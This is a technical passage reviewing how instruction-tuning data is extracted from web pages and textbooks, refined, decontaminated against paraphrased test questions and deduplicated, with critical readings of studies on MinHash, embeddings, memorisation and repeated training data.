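Errors in the textbooks are unlikely to have caused most of the 45-point fall. Without refinement the model scored 20.4% on the specialised science tests, most of which are multiple-choice. One of them, PIQA, has only two options per question, so guessing would give 50%. A model can score below chance if it gives its answers in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise, or doesn't answer at all. Unrefined textbook answers are often a bare number or a pointer to another page, and a model that learns to reply like this will fail a test that requires reasoning followed by a clearly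 marked answer. The experiment shows that raw extracted pairs were unusable for this purpose. It is much weaker evidence for the value of correcting false statements, because refinement changed the form, completeness and accuracy of the answers all at once.

The choice of refining model also mattered, but less. Data refined by Llama 3.3 70B gave an average score of 55.5%. Fan and colleagues compare this with 58.33% for DeepSeek-V3, but the subject averages they list for DeepSeek-V3 come from the run that scored 57.33%. The actual difference is therefore probably 1.8 points, not 2.8.

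In another experiment, Fan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 solve the 55,000 hardest questions without seeing the textbook. The model trained with these answers scored 58.28%, compared with 58.33% with the answers refined from the books. The 0.05-point difference doesn't support their suggestion that access to the book reduces invented content, but it doesn't refute it either, because the replaced answers made up only about 8% of the dataset.

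### Decontamination when the wording has changed

The traditional way to find leaked test questions is to look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Yue and colleagues dropped every web page that shared a run of ten words with a question or answer in their tests. This catches copies, but a small change of wording is enough to defeat it. Suppose a test contains this question (an invented example):

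"How long should you simmer dried chickpeas after soaking them overnight in cold water?"

It has 14 words and therefore five runs of ten. A cooking forum might have this instead:

"After an overnight soak in cold water, how long do dried chickpeas need to simmer?"

A reworded question can have the same answer as the original but share no run of words longer than "in cold water", so a filter that looks for shared runs of ten words, or even four, misses it. A translated question shares no words at all. Looking for shorter runs catches more rewordings but also flags innocent text. For example, the five-word run "Which of the following is" appears in many unrelated multiple-choice questions. A ten-word filter also misses any test question with fewer than ten words.

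Fan and colleagues instead had Llama 3.3 70B look for paraphrases of each training question among the five most similar test questions, as the first section described. Because an embedding search finds those five, the model has to check only about 3.6 million pairs for 728,767 training questions. Without the search, it would have to check 7.3 billion pairs for every 10,000 test questions.

The check misses a paraphrase that isn't among the five nearest questions, and it removes a good example if the language model wrongly labels a similar question as the same one. The second error may be common, as the check removed about 25% of the pairs in medicine and biology but only 4% in mathematics, which suggests that some of the matches are coincidental. Medical exams and textbooks cover the same standard facts, so two people can write nearly the same question about a drug's side effects without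 either copying the other. Whether such a match counts as contamination depends on what the test is for.

Fan and colleagues also ran their check on three public science datasets whose developers had used n-gram matching. They then trained models on each dataset with and without the pairs the check found.

| Dataset | Pairs removed | Share of pairs | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
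| SCP-116K | 19,000 | 7% | 55.31% | 53.68% |
| NaturalReasoning | 66,000 | 6% | 57.13% | 57.44% |
| Nemotron-Science | 164,000 | 27% | 56.60% | 56.15% |
| TextbookReasoning | 76,927 | 11% | 58.57% | 58.33% |

They take the three falls in score as confirmation that the check found leaked questions. This is plausible for SCP-116K, but removing more than a quarter of Nemotron-Science's pairs lowered its score by less than half a point, which is hard to explain if most of those pairs were leaked questions that inflated the score. Removing pairs on the same subjects as the test could also lower a score slightly even if none had leaked. A control that removed the same number of pairs on the same subjects at random would settle this by showing whether the score falls as much. Differences of a quarter of a point are in any case too small to interpret without repeated runs.

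In these four datasets, leaks that word matching missed seem to have added less than two points to the average score. Some of WebInstruct's gains may also come from leaks, because its developers relied on ten-word matching and drew on quiz sites, which are a likely place to find reworded exam questions. But leaks that add a few points would not explain a gain of 20 or more.

### Chinese forums and encyclopedias

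COIG-CQIA uses different rules for each source, because the signs of a good text differ from site to site. Texts from Zhihu needed more than 50 upvotes. On SegmentFault, a programming forum, an answer needed at least five upvotes, but the person who asked the question also had to have accepted it, and the post had to date from after 2018, since programming advice goes out of date. From Xiaohongshu, where people share travel, food and shopping tips, the dataset includes only posts of 500 to 2,000 characters that don't mention another user or refer to a picture. Metadata such as upvotes and accepted answers takes almost no work to use and records human judgements that aren't in the text, though upvotes reflect whether readers liked an answer more than whether it is true.

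The templates that turned texts into pairs differed in the same way. An encyclopedia entry became the answer to a request to explain the concept, and a how-to article became the answer to its title. A user's film review on Douban, a site for books and films, became the answer to a request for a review of that film.

The Zhihu answers went through the cheapest filters first, so only 100,000 of the 10 million reached GPT-4 and only 8,000 reached human reviewers. Keyword rules for sensitive or potentially harmful words made the largest cut, removing 95% of the answers that had enough upvotes. It is unlikely that so many popular answers were harmful, so the rules probably removed many good ones that used a listed word in a harmless sense.

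The human reviewers kept about 70% of the answers that GPT-4 had scored above 8. The rest may not have been good enough, or the reviewers may have passed over some acceptable answers in favour of better ones. The size of the final Zhihu set is unclear. The appendix gives 5,600 answers after human review, but the dataset overview lists 8,837, which is closer to the number before review.

People also checked 100 pairs from the finished dataset and judged 98 correct. Given the sample size, the plausible range for the whole dataset is about 93% to 99%. The sample averages only five or six pairs for each of the 18 sources, so the check could easily have missed a source with serious problems.

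Liang and colleagues trained models on the sources separately, but never with a cleaning step left out. We therefore can't tell from their work whether the keyword rules helped or whether GPT-4's scores were worth paying for. A random 5,600 of the 2 million upvoted answers might have done as well. Good final results don't show that each step helped, because good sources or other good steps can make up for a harmful one.

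Liang and colleagues compared sources by training Qwen2-7B on each one and having GPT-4o grade its answers to about 200 prompts. The model scored 53.7 before this training, 63.7 after training on Zhihu answers, and 30.2 after training on how-to articles from WikiHow. Ruozhiba, a forum for riddles and absurd logical traps, produced the highest score by far, 83.5, with only 240 pairs.

Liang and colleagues think that the riddles teach careful reasoning and that the WikiHow instructions are too much alike. If they are right about WikiHow, training only on recipes may cause the same problem. But the first result has another possible explanation. GPT-4, rather than the forum's users, wrote the Ruozhiba answers, and people had it try again until it got each one right. A closely related model then graded the test and may have preferred answers in GPT-4's style. Liang and colleagues could have tested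 this by having GPT-4 rewrite 240 Zhihu answers and training on those.

### Arabic recipe pages

The recipe data for *Jais 2* went through two Gemini prompts. The first cleaned the titles. It removed phrases such as "how to make" and "with video", so that only the name of the dish was left. The second received the title, ingredients and steps, and returned these fields:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
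| Steps | A numbered list, with tips and warnings marked separately |
| Text of the steps | The same content as readable prose, with serving and storage advice |
| Text of the ingredients | The list without page code or stray symbols |
| Ingredient dictionary | Each ingredient with its quantity, or a blank if the page gave none |
| Misplaced steps | Instructions that the page had put among the ingredients |
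| Validity flag | True for a real recipe, otherwise false |
| Reason | A short explanation in Arabic if the flag is false |

The field for misplaced steps is for cooking instructions printed among the ingredients, a common defect on recipe pages that is hard to repair with a simple rule. Without this field, if a site printed "heat the oven to 180 degrees" under the ingredients, a template would include it as an item to buy. One suggestion in the prompt is to look for lines that start with a verb.

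Recording a reason for each rejection makes the filter easier to check. A developer can sort the rejected recipes by reason, read 50 from each group and see whether the model is rejecting good ones. If the filter recorded only true or false, as FoodEarth's relevance filter does, the developer would have to work out the reason for every recipe. The published total of 64,987 recipes is from before this check, so it doesn't show how many the flag rejected.

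The prompt doesn't include a check that the quantities make sense, so the salty pancake recipe would pass. After cleaning, the developers used templates to turn each recipe into several kinds of pair, including requests for the whole recipe or just the ingredients, and questions about whether a dish contains a particular ingredient. One extraction error can therefore produce several false answers. If Gemini leaves almonds out of a cake's ingredient list, the model learns that the cake has no almonds, which could be dangerous for someone with an allergy.

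The same developers were more cautious with questions and answers from a website on Islamic law. They told a smaller Gemini model to delete greetings, reference numbers and links, and not to summarise or paraphrase anything. Deleting text can still lose something important, but it is much less likely than rewriting to add something false. Before deleting anything, the model checked whether the answer mostly referred the reader to another ruling. The developers left out such answers because they contain little information on their own. A similar rule would suit forum threads in which the best answer is "see the other thread".

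To decontaminate the data, the developers compared each recipe's title, ingredients and steps with those of the recipes behind their cooking test, and removed any that matched or were very similar. They did this before generating any questions. Comparing whole recipes makes sense when one text produces many questions, because a filter that compares only questions might remove "Does this cake contain almonds?" but keep the recipe, which contains the answer.

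### Writing an instruction for an existing text

A lot of useful web text answers a question it never states, so an extraction prompt has no question to find. An article on packing for a trip is one example. To use such text, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, trained a LLaMA model on 3,200 human-written instruction-answer pairs to predict the instruction from the answer. The model then wrote instructions for 502,133 passages, each taken from under a heading on a web page.

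Many of the resulting pairs were poor because the passage was bad or the instruction didn't fit it. A second model, trained on the same 3,200 pairs in the normal direction, rated the new pairs on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues trained an improved model on the top-rated pairs and the original ones, used it to rate the pairs again, and trained the final model on its selection. In the second round, 195,043 pairs scored at least 4, and 41,821 (8% of all pairs) scored at least 4.5.

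Li and colleagues also trained on unselected pairs, effectively a random baseline. Adding more of these did not improve the model, but adding more of the top-rated pairs did, even though the rating models were not very precise. Selection can only keep or drop whole passages, so it does not remove an advertisement from an otherwise excellent passage.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *REInstruct*, added refinement to this method. They first selected passages of 1,200 to 3,000 characters that had four to ten paragraphs beginning with a command ("Travel light") or an "-ing" form, and at most one other paragraph. They rejected passages with more than two words like "I", "my" or "she", more than two words in capitals, more than one question mark, or symbols common in advertising, such as ®. These rules find tidy advice articles but would reject most recipes, because each ingredient line counts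 as a paragraph that doesn't begin with a command.

After a reverse-trained model wrote an instruction, another model rewrote the passage as a direct answer to that instruction. Chen and colleagues trained this rewriting model on 4,000 examples from ChatGPT, deliberately keeping those in which ChatGPT apologised that the passage did not contain the answer. The rewriting model learned to apologise in the same situation, so they removed pairs whose instruction and passage didn't match by searching for "sorry". About 78% of the words in the rewritten answers also appeared in the original passages.

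Chen and colleagues tested each part of the method by adding 8,000 new pairs to about 3,000 written by people. They scored each resulting model by the share of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred its answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

| Pairs added | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.70% |
| Selected passages, rewritten (full method) | 63.78% |
| Random passages, rewritten | 61.42% |
| Selected passages, not rewritten | 49.19% |
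| Selected passages, rewritten by a model trained without ChatGPT's examples | 56.63% |
| The model's own answers, without the passages | 59.76% |

The margin of error for one score is about 3.3 points, so the 2.4 points that selection seems to add could be chance, but the 14.6 points from rewriting could not. Adding unrewritten passages gave worse results than adding no data. Rewriting helped about half as much when the rewriting model had not been trained on examples from ChatGPT. Those examples may have made the model better at rewriting, or GPT-4 may give higher ratings to answers that sound like ChatGPT's.

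This conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that selected passages improve a model without rewriting. Chen and colleagues re-ran that method with 32,000 pairs and also got 49.19%, well below the model trained only on pairs written by people. They used a different web corpus, so the quality of the passages may have differed. Researchers also tend to put less effort into a competing method than their own, so the re-run is weak evidence that the original result was wrong.

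Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, relied even less on the original text. Their method has two branches. In the first, the page becomes part of the instruction. A language model writes a request to rework the page, such as by summarizing it in a certain style, and then carries out the request. The second branch uses the draft-and-revise procedure from the first section, in which the model drafts a fluent answer in the right style and the revision adds facts from the page. The first branch produced twice as many pairs as the second. Making 100,000 pairs with GPT-4o-mini cost $38.57.

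Leaving out the revision made little difference. The average fell from 28.4 to 27.9 on tests of following instructions and from 52.4 to 51.9 on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The largest loss in the second group was 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Fan and colleagues had a similar result with 55,000 hard questions, where the model's own solutions were about as useful as those based on the book. For common subjects, a capable model may be able to write a good training answer without the source page. This may not hold for facts that the model doesn't know, such as the steps of a regional dish, and such errors would hardly affect scores on standard tests.

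Jiang and colleagues also applied the WebInstruct method and instruction backtranslation to the same web pages, with the same language model (Llama 3 70B) and 100,000 pairs each. Over several tests of following instructions, a Llama 3 8B model averaged 7.3 without instruction tuning, 10.0 after training on the WebInstruct version, 13.7 with backtranslation and 28.2 with their own method. This comparison is better than most because it holds the pages, model and amount of data constant. But the WebInstruct method needs pages that contain questions and answers, which its developers used two rounds of classifiers to find. It had much less to extract from general web pages.

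### Choosing documents before paying for extraction

Extraction wastes a lot of money on text that contains nothing useful. In WebInstruct, a 72-billion-parameter model processed 18 million pages and found no question-answer pairs in about 12.6 million of them. In the textbook project, only 13% of the chunks contained questions.

EQUAL, a method published in 2025, is designed to avoid this by choosing documents during extraction. It first clusters the documents by their embeddings. Embedding a document takes far less compute than having a large model read it and write out question-answer pairs. EQUAL trains the embedding model to place each document near the question-answer pairs it contains, because similar pages can yield quite different questions.

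It then treats the clusters as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others. The method extracts pairs from a few documents in a cluster and measures how closely they resemble examples of the target task. Clusters with good results get more of the budget. Clusters it has hardly sampled get a bonus, because a few poor documents may not represent the whole cluster. After each round, it updates its estimates and chooses again.

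Suppose a developer uses EQUAL to extract pairs about cooking problems from two clusters of documents, one of restaurant reviews and one of forum threads on failed cakes. After 20 documents from each, the reviews have yielded almost no such pairs and the threads many, so most of the remaining budget goes to the threads. WebInstruct's developers made a similar choice by website, but they made it before extraction and could not correct it afterwards. EQUAL needs a sample of the target task for comparison, and if that sample comes from the test itself, the method will favor documents that contain the test questions. It also selects documents for their resemblance to the sample rather than their accuracy, so a thread full of confident but wrong advice about sunken cakes can receive as much of the budget as a thread with correct advice.

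## Tests of duplicate removal

Duplicate removal cut the number of textbook pairs by 19%, more than any later step. Fan and colleagues did not train a model with the duplicates left in, so their results don't show whether removing them helped. Other researchers have measured how accurately each method finds duplicates, and some have tested how repeated text affects the models trained on it. Most of these training experiments concern pretraining, and the recent ones on instruction tuning seem to contradict each other.

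### Exact matching

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Identical texts get the same number, and different texts almost never do. To remove exact duplicates, a program reads each text once, computes its number, and deletes the text if that number has come up before. This is fast even for billions of texts, but it misses copies that differ by even one comma.

Exact matching can also find copied passages inside longer texts. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) deleted repeated runs of 50 tokens, which removed 7.18% of the tokens in C4, a large collection of web pages. One 61-word sentence offering ideas for weddings occurred 61,036 times. This method does little for short texts, and many instructions have fewer than 50 tokens. In a dataset of single news sentences, 90% of the examples were also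 that short and so could not match.

In *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), exact matching flagged 5.81% of 13,197 prompts from real chatbot users as duplicates, while MinHash, which the textbook project used, flagged 31.32%. The gap gives an idea of how much exact matching misses, but nobody labelled the prompts by hand, so some of the extra matches may be different requests in similar words.

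### MinHash and Jaccard similarity

MinHash treats a text as a set of n-grams. The Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B is the number of n-grams they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity (J) is 1 for identical sets of n-grams and 0 for sets with nothing in common. It depends heavily on the length of the n-grams. If two questions of 14 different words differ only in one word in the middle, they share 13 of 15 distinct words, so J is 0.87. They share 9 of 15 three-word runs (0.60) and only 5 of 15 five-word runs (0.33). A threshold such as 0.6 therefore means little unless the developer also gives the n-gram length.

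Comparing full sets of n-grams is slow, so MinHash replaces each set with a short list of numbers called its signature. A hash function gives every n-gram an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. It repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions to get a signature of 100 values.

Two texts agree on any one of these values with probability J. Each distinct n-gram in the two texts is equally likely to have the smallest number. If both texts contain the n-gram with the smallest number, it is the smallest in both, so their values agree. If only one text contains it, the other text's smallest number must be larger, so the values differ. The chance of agreement is therefore the number of shared n-grams divided by the total number of distinct n-grams, which is J.

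The share of matching values in two signatures estimates J. With k hash functions, the standard error is √(J(1 − J)/k), or about 0.05 for J = 0.6 and k = 100.

### Avoiding half a trillion comparisons

Short signatures don't reduce the number of pairs to compare. A million texts form about 500 billion pairs, and a program that checks 100,000 pairs a second would need 58 days. Ten million texts would take almost 16 years, because ten times as many texts form about a hundred times as many pairs.

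Banding avoids comparing most pairs of texts. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r values and compares two texts only if all r values agree in at least one band. It finds these pairs by sorting the texts into bins according to the contents of each band, so it doesn't have to check every pair.

Suppose two texts have similarity s. All r values in a band agree with probability s^r, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r. All b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The program therefore catches the pair with probability

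1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With b = 20 bands of r = 5 values, a pair with similarity s = 0.3 matches in a single band with probability 0.3^5 = 0.00243, and in at least one of the 20 with probability 0.05. The probability that the program catches the pair rises to 0.80 at s = 0.6 and to above 0.999 at s = 0.8. It rises most steeply near s = (1/b)^(1/r), which is 0.55 here.

Developers have chosen very different settings. Hugging Face used 14 bands of 8 hashes for FineWeb, its 2024 web dataset of 15 trillion tokens. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, used 15 bands of 2 on ten million scanned newspaper articles.

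| Bands × values | Signature length | Caught at s = 0.3 | Caught at s = 0.6 | Caught at s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 5 | 100 | 5% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 14 × 8 (FineWeb) | 112 | 0.1% | 21% | 92% |
| 450 × 20 (C4 and other text) | 9,000 | almost 0% | 2% | 99.5% |
| 15 × 2 (newspapers) | 30 | 76% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Longer signatures allow a sharper cut-off but take more computing. The newspaper setting catches badly damaged copies, but it also catches 3.7% of pairs that share only a twentieth of their n-grams, and a large archive contains many such pairs. For the textbook project's threshold of 0.6, 20 bands of 5 would be a reasonable choice, though it would miss a fifth of the pairs at exactly 0.6 and catch almost half of those at 0.5.

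A slower check can remove some of these false matches. Lee and colleagues kept a match only if the two texts had an edit similarity above 0.8. To calculate edit similarity, they divided the number of tokens that have to change to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracted the result from 1.

### Embeddings and SemDeDup

"Boil the noodles until just firm" and "cook your pasta al dente" share no words, so MinHash cannot match them, but embeddings can. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which FoodEarth's developers also used:

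cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in a and b, and |a| is the length of a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

SemDeDup, a method from 2023, reduces the number of comparisons by grouping the embeddings into clusters and computing cosine similarities only within each cluster. It keeps one text from every group whose similarity exceeds a threshold. A million texts in 1,000 equal clusters need about 500 million comparisons instead of 500 billion. However, the method misses copies that fall in different clusters.

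Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2024), in *LSHBloom*, object that such methods need a lot of computation because a language model has to process every text. That matters for billions of web pages, but much less for instruction data. Silcock and colleagues removed duplicates from their ten million articles in under 12 hours on one graphics processor. Computing the embeddings took about nine hours, and comparing them without clustering them first took about three. MinHash took just under four hours.

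### Two granola recipes

Suppose two 150-word granola recipes are identical, except that one has almonds where the other has raisins. Each names the ingredient twice, once in the list and once in the directions. With runs of three words, each recipe has 148 n-grams, six of which contain the ingredient. The recipes therefore share 142 of 154 distinct n-grams, and their Jaccard similarity J is 0.92. Banding with 20 bands of five rows is practically certain to catch the pair. Their edit similarity is 0.99, so the slower check would confirm the match. Embeddings would probably match them too, since both texts are about making granola.

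Two granola recipes can be near-duplicates in wording but different recipes for someone with an almond allergy, because one contains almonds and the other has no nuts. If the filter keeps only the almond version, it adds no errors to the data, but the model loses an example of granola that this person could eat. The loss is worse if a template has already turned the recipes into questions. The answer to "Does this granola contain almonds?" is "yes" for one recipe and "no" for the other, and a filter that compares only the questions deletes one of the answers.

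Near-duplicate filters can match texts that state different facts. Lee and colleagues found two near-duplicate advertisements in C4, one for flights from Halifax to Basel and the other for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. Deleting one does little harm to a model that is learning English from web pages, but it would remove a fact from a dataset meant to teach a model to answer questions about flights.

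A fairly simple remedy for recipes is to compare the ingredients separately and delete a recipe only if its ingredients also match. The ingredient dictionary that Gemini produced for *Jais 2* would make this easy. Comparing quantities would also help with the pancake recipe, because the filter could then send copies with different amounts of salt to a reviewer instead of deleting one.

### How many copies each method finds

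To test a duplicate finder, researchers need to know where all the copies are, which is not known for large collections. Silcock and colleagues avoided this problem by using old newspapers. American papers printed the same agency stories within a few days of each other, so annotators could find every copy by reading the front pages for a few dates. The full dataset has 27,210 articles, and two annotators agreed on 98.1% of the pairs they both labelled.

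The scores use the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well a method's groups match the annotators' groups. Perfect agreement scores 100, and random grouping scores about 0.

| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Standard embeddings | 70 |
| MinHash | 73.7 |
| Full comparison of n-grams | 75.0 |
| Embeddings trained on labelled copies | 91.5 |
| Trained embeddings, with a second model checking the closest pairs | 93.7 |

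MinHash used only ten hash functions in this test, which made its estimates rough. But the full comparison, which has no estimation error, scored barely higher, so the problem is relying on word overlap. Scanning errors and cuts by local editors had changed the copies so much that their average Jaccard similarity on three-word runs was 0.30. Using 20 bands of five hashes catches a pair with that similarity about one time in 20. Of the true copies, 19% shared no run of ten words, so a decontamination filter like the one for WebInstruct would have missed them, even though nobody had deliberately reworded them.

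Embeddings did much better than MinHash only after training on labelled copies from the same kind of newspaper. Without that training, they did slightly worse than MinHash. Most developers who clean instruction data use embedding models without further training, so they should not expect a score of 91.5. The definition of a copy also matters. The annotators treated an updated version of a story as a different article, a case similar to the two granola recipes, and updated stories were among the trained model's typical errors.

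The trained embeddings also worked well on modern text. On about 13 million web news articles, they found ten times as many groups of copies as a strict form of MinHash did. In a sample of 50 groups that only the embeddings found, 20% were wrong, compared with 44% of the groups that only MinHash found.

MinHash looks better in a test by Khan and colleagues on 50,000 scientific documents. They made the duplicates by extracting text from the same PDF with different software or by cutting documents short. MinHash found between 70% and 90% of them, depending on how common duplicates were, and few of its matches were false. Methods that match whole paragraphs exactly had much lower recall (below 40% for one of them), because a single misread character breaks a match.

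The two tests disagree partly because Khan and colleagues' task was easier. Two different scientific papers rarely look alike, whereas two reports on the same election often do. Khan and colleagues also found that single words and a threshold of 0.5 worked best. These settings suit damaged text because they tolerate many differences between copies. They would probably do badly on recipes, because most cake recipes use the same few dozen words and recipes for different cakes could be mistaken for copies.

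### Redundancy within the embeddings

Standard embeddings may do poorly partly because even unrelated texts have similar embeddings. Suppose each embedding is the sum of a part shared by all texts and a part of its own, which is at right angles to the shared part and to every other text's own part. If the shared part is three times as long as each text's own part, two unrelated texts have a cosine similarity of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, the threshold that FoodEarth's developers first tried. That threshold would then not separate copies from unrelated texts.

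Shu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection*, studied a related problem in data selection, using a method that picks the training examples whose embeddings are closest to those of test questions. They replaced every number in the training examples' embeddings with +1 or −1, according to its sign, and the method still chose almost the same examples. A model trained on these examples scored 87.72% on the GSM8K mathematics test, compared with 87.64% for a model trained on examples chosen with the original embeddings.

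Shu and colleagues conclude that the embeddings are highly redundant. This experiment alone is weak evidence, because the signs of several thousand numbers preserve most of the information about the angle between two embeddings even if the numbers are independent. Their tests of shorter embeddings are better evidence. In one set of tests, they cut the embeddings from 4,096 numbers to various lengths, and 768 gave the best results.

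Their remedy, Compressed Representation Data Selection, has two versions. CRDS-W uses whitening, which subtracts the average embedding, removing the common part in the example above, and then rotates and rescales the result so that its dimensions are uncorrelated and vary equally. It keeps only the dimensions that varied most before the rescaling. CRDS-R takes embeddings from the last 18 layers of a model instead of only the last one, shrinks each with a random projection (multiplication by a matrix of random numbers), and joins the results into an embedding of the original length.

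Each version selected 70,000 examples from a pool of two million, and a 16-billion-parameter model was trained on each selection. The scores are averages over four tests and five runs.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 2 million examples | 83.25% |
| 70,000 at random | 82.58% |
| 70,000, original embeddings | 82.60% |
| 70,000, CRDS-R | 83.26% |
| 70,000, CRDS-W | 83.96% |

With the original embeddings, selection was no better than chance. CRDS-W beat the random baseline by 1.4 points and training on the whole pool by 0.7. Both differences are small, and they may be slightly inflated because Shu and colleagues reported the better of two embedding lengths for CRDS-W. As with EQUAL, choosing examples that resemble the test questions would also favour any test questions that had leaked into the pool. Shu and colleagues did not test whether whitening helps to find duplicates.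 Silcock and colleagues' labelled newspapers would be a good dataset for that test.

### Repeated text in pretraining

In the best-known test of how duplicates affect a model, Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 with and without duplicate removal. The model trained on the original data copied more than 1% of its unprompted output word for word from that data. Removing duplicates cut this share by about 90%, and the resulting models predicted new text at least as well.

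Memorisation of a passage rises faster than the number of copies in the training data. Silcock and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, in which models reproduced a passage that occurred ten times about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. According to research cited in *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, near-duplicates add to memorisation at 0.8 times the rate of exact copies, so removing only exact copies leaves much of the problem. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that models memorise less after duplicates are removed, but noted that no method fast enough for very large datasets finds every copy.

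Repetition can also make a model worse in general. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of them unique and the rest a small sample repeated. When 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, making up 10% of the training tokens, a model with 800 million parameters performed only as well as one half its size. Repeating the sample a few times or a very large number of times did little harm. The damage peaked in between, they suspect because the model can just about memorise the sample but uses much of its capacity to do so.

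Removing more duplicates does not always produce better training data. Hugging Face first removed duplicates across all the web crawls in FineWeb, which deleted more than 90% of the data in the oldest crawls. Models trained on the remaining data were hardly better than models trained with the duplicates. For one old crawl, the 10% that was kept was worse training data than the 90% that was deleted. Removing duplicates only within each crawl worked much better. Hugging Face suspects that most of the benefit comes from deleting huge groups of copies, and that pages nobody has copied are often of poor quality. Something similar could be true of recipes, since people tend to copy the ones they like.

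Small tests of duplicate removal can mislead if they use only one learning rate (the setting for how far each training step changes the model). In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 125 million parameters on a web dataset and on a version of it with stricter duplicate removal. The original dataset gave better results at one learning rate, and the stricter version gave better results at a slightly higher one.

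### Whether a model copies its recipes

In *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*, Kvapil and Fajčík (2025) looked for memorisation in recipes that Mixtral, an open language model, wrote for 20 dishes. They collected 18 web recipes for each dish, and seven annotators spent 148 hours checking which of the ingredients and actions in Mixtral's recipes also appeared in the web recipes.

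Only eight of 247 ingredients had no exact match, including the black beans in a chilli and the whole milk in a chocolate mousse. Kvapil and Fajčík searched again with the missing ingredient's name added and found a matching recipe every time. They infer that Mixtral uses only ingredients that appeared in its training data.

The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The search covered the web, not Mixtral's training data, and a search for chilli with black beans will find matching recipes whether or not a model has memorised one. A recipe by an experienced cook would probably pass the same test. Long runs of identical wording, or an odd detail that occurs in only one source, would be better evidence of memorisation. The result for actions is less clear-cut. About 8% had no exact match, but 12 of these 29 were steps for making fresh pasta, in a dish for which all the collected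 pages used ready-made pasta.

Kvapil and Fajčík describe the study as work in progress and plan to automate it. To test duplicate removal, it would be useful to train one model on recipes with copies and another on the same recipes without them, then compare how much of the recipes each model reproduces.

### Repeated examples in instruction tuning

Developers often repeat instruction data on purpose by training for several epochs (passes through the dataset). Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions about this practice.

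O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that training on new examples works better than repeating old ones. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on business tasks and measured the validation loss, which is the loss on similar examples kept out of training. In 12 comparisons, they kept the total number of steps the same but used more examples and fewer passes, such as one pass over 10,000 examples instead of two over 5,000. The loss was lower every time, by an average of 16%. With 5,000 examples, the loss was lowest after about two passes and then rose.

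Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that repeating training examples worked much better than adding new ones. They trained base models on long worked solutions, some of them thousands of tokens in length, and fixed the number of training steps at 51,200. They measured average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a test of graduate-level science.

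| Epochs × examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 × 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 × 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 × 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Kopiczko and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B did more than twice as well when trained on 400 examples repeated 128 times as on 51,200 different ones. A poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain this, because they picked the rate that worked best for a single epoch and used it in every run. But the smallest model was best at 8 epochs and lost more than half its accuracy by 128. The gains stopped at about the point where a model could predict nearly every token of its training data, and they recommend using this as a signal to stop training.

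The two studies conflict much less when compared on the same measure. Validation loss also rose with repetition in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, while accuracy improved. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments with 5,000 examples, scores on the business tasks held steady or rose through eight epochs, even as the loss worsened. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts the exact wording of the held-out answers. A heavily trained model puts most of its probability on its own wording, so it does badly on this measure even if its answers are right.

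The models also had different things to learn. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B finished only about 24% of its answers and ran out of space while reasoning on the rest. After 32 epochs, it finished about 89%. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so this change alone could account for the whole gain in accuracy. Among finished answers, roughly 72% were correct for the one-epoch model and 44% for the 32-epoch model, although the one-epoch model probably finished mainly the easier questions. Repetition seems to have taught the model to finish long solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues consider the cause unexplained, and suggest that repetition may draw out abilities the base model already has.

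O'Neill and colleagues' 8B models scored 0.78 before training on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, so they had more of this ability to lose. Training on a narrow task lowered their scores, and extra epochs often lowered them further. For example, one model trained on customer support scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Kopiczko and colleagues report that repetition caused no additional forgetting, but they measured forgetting with the knowledge test MMLU, which might miss a decline in instruction following.

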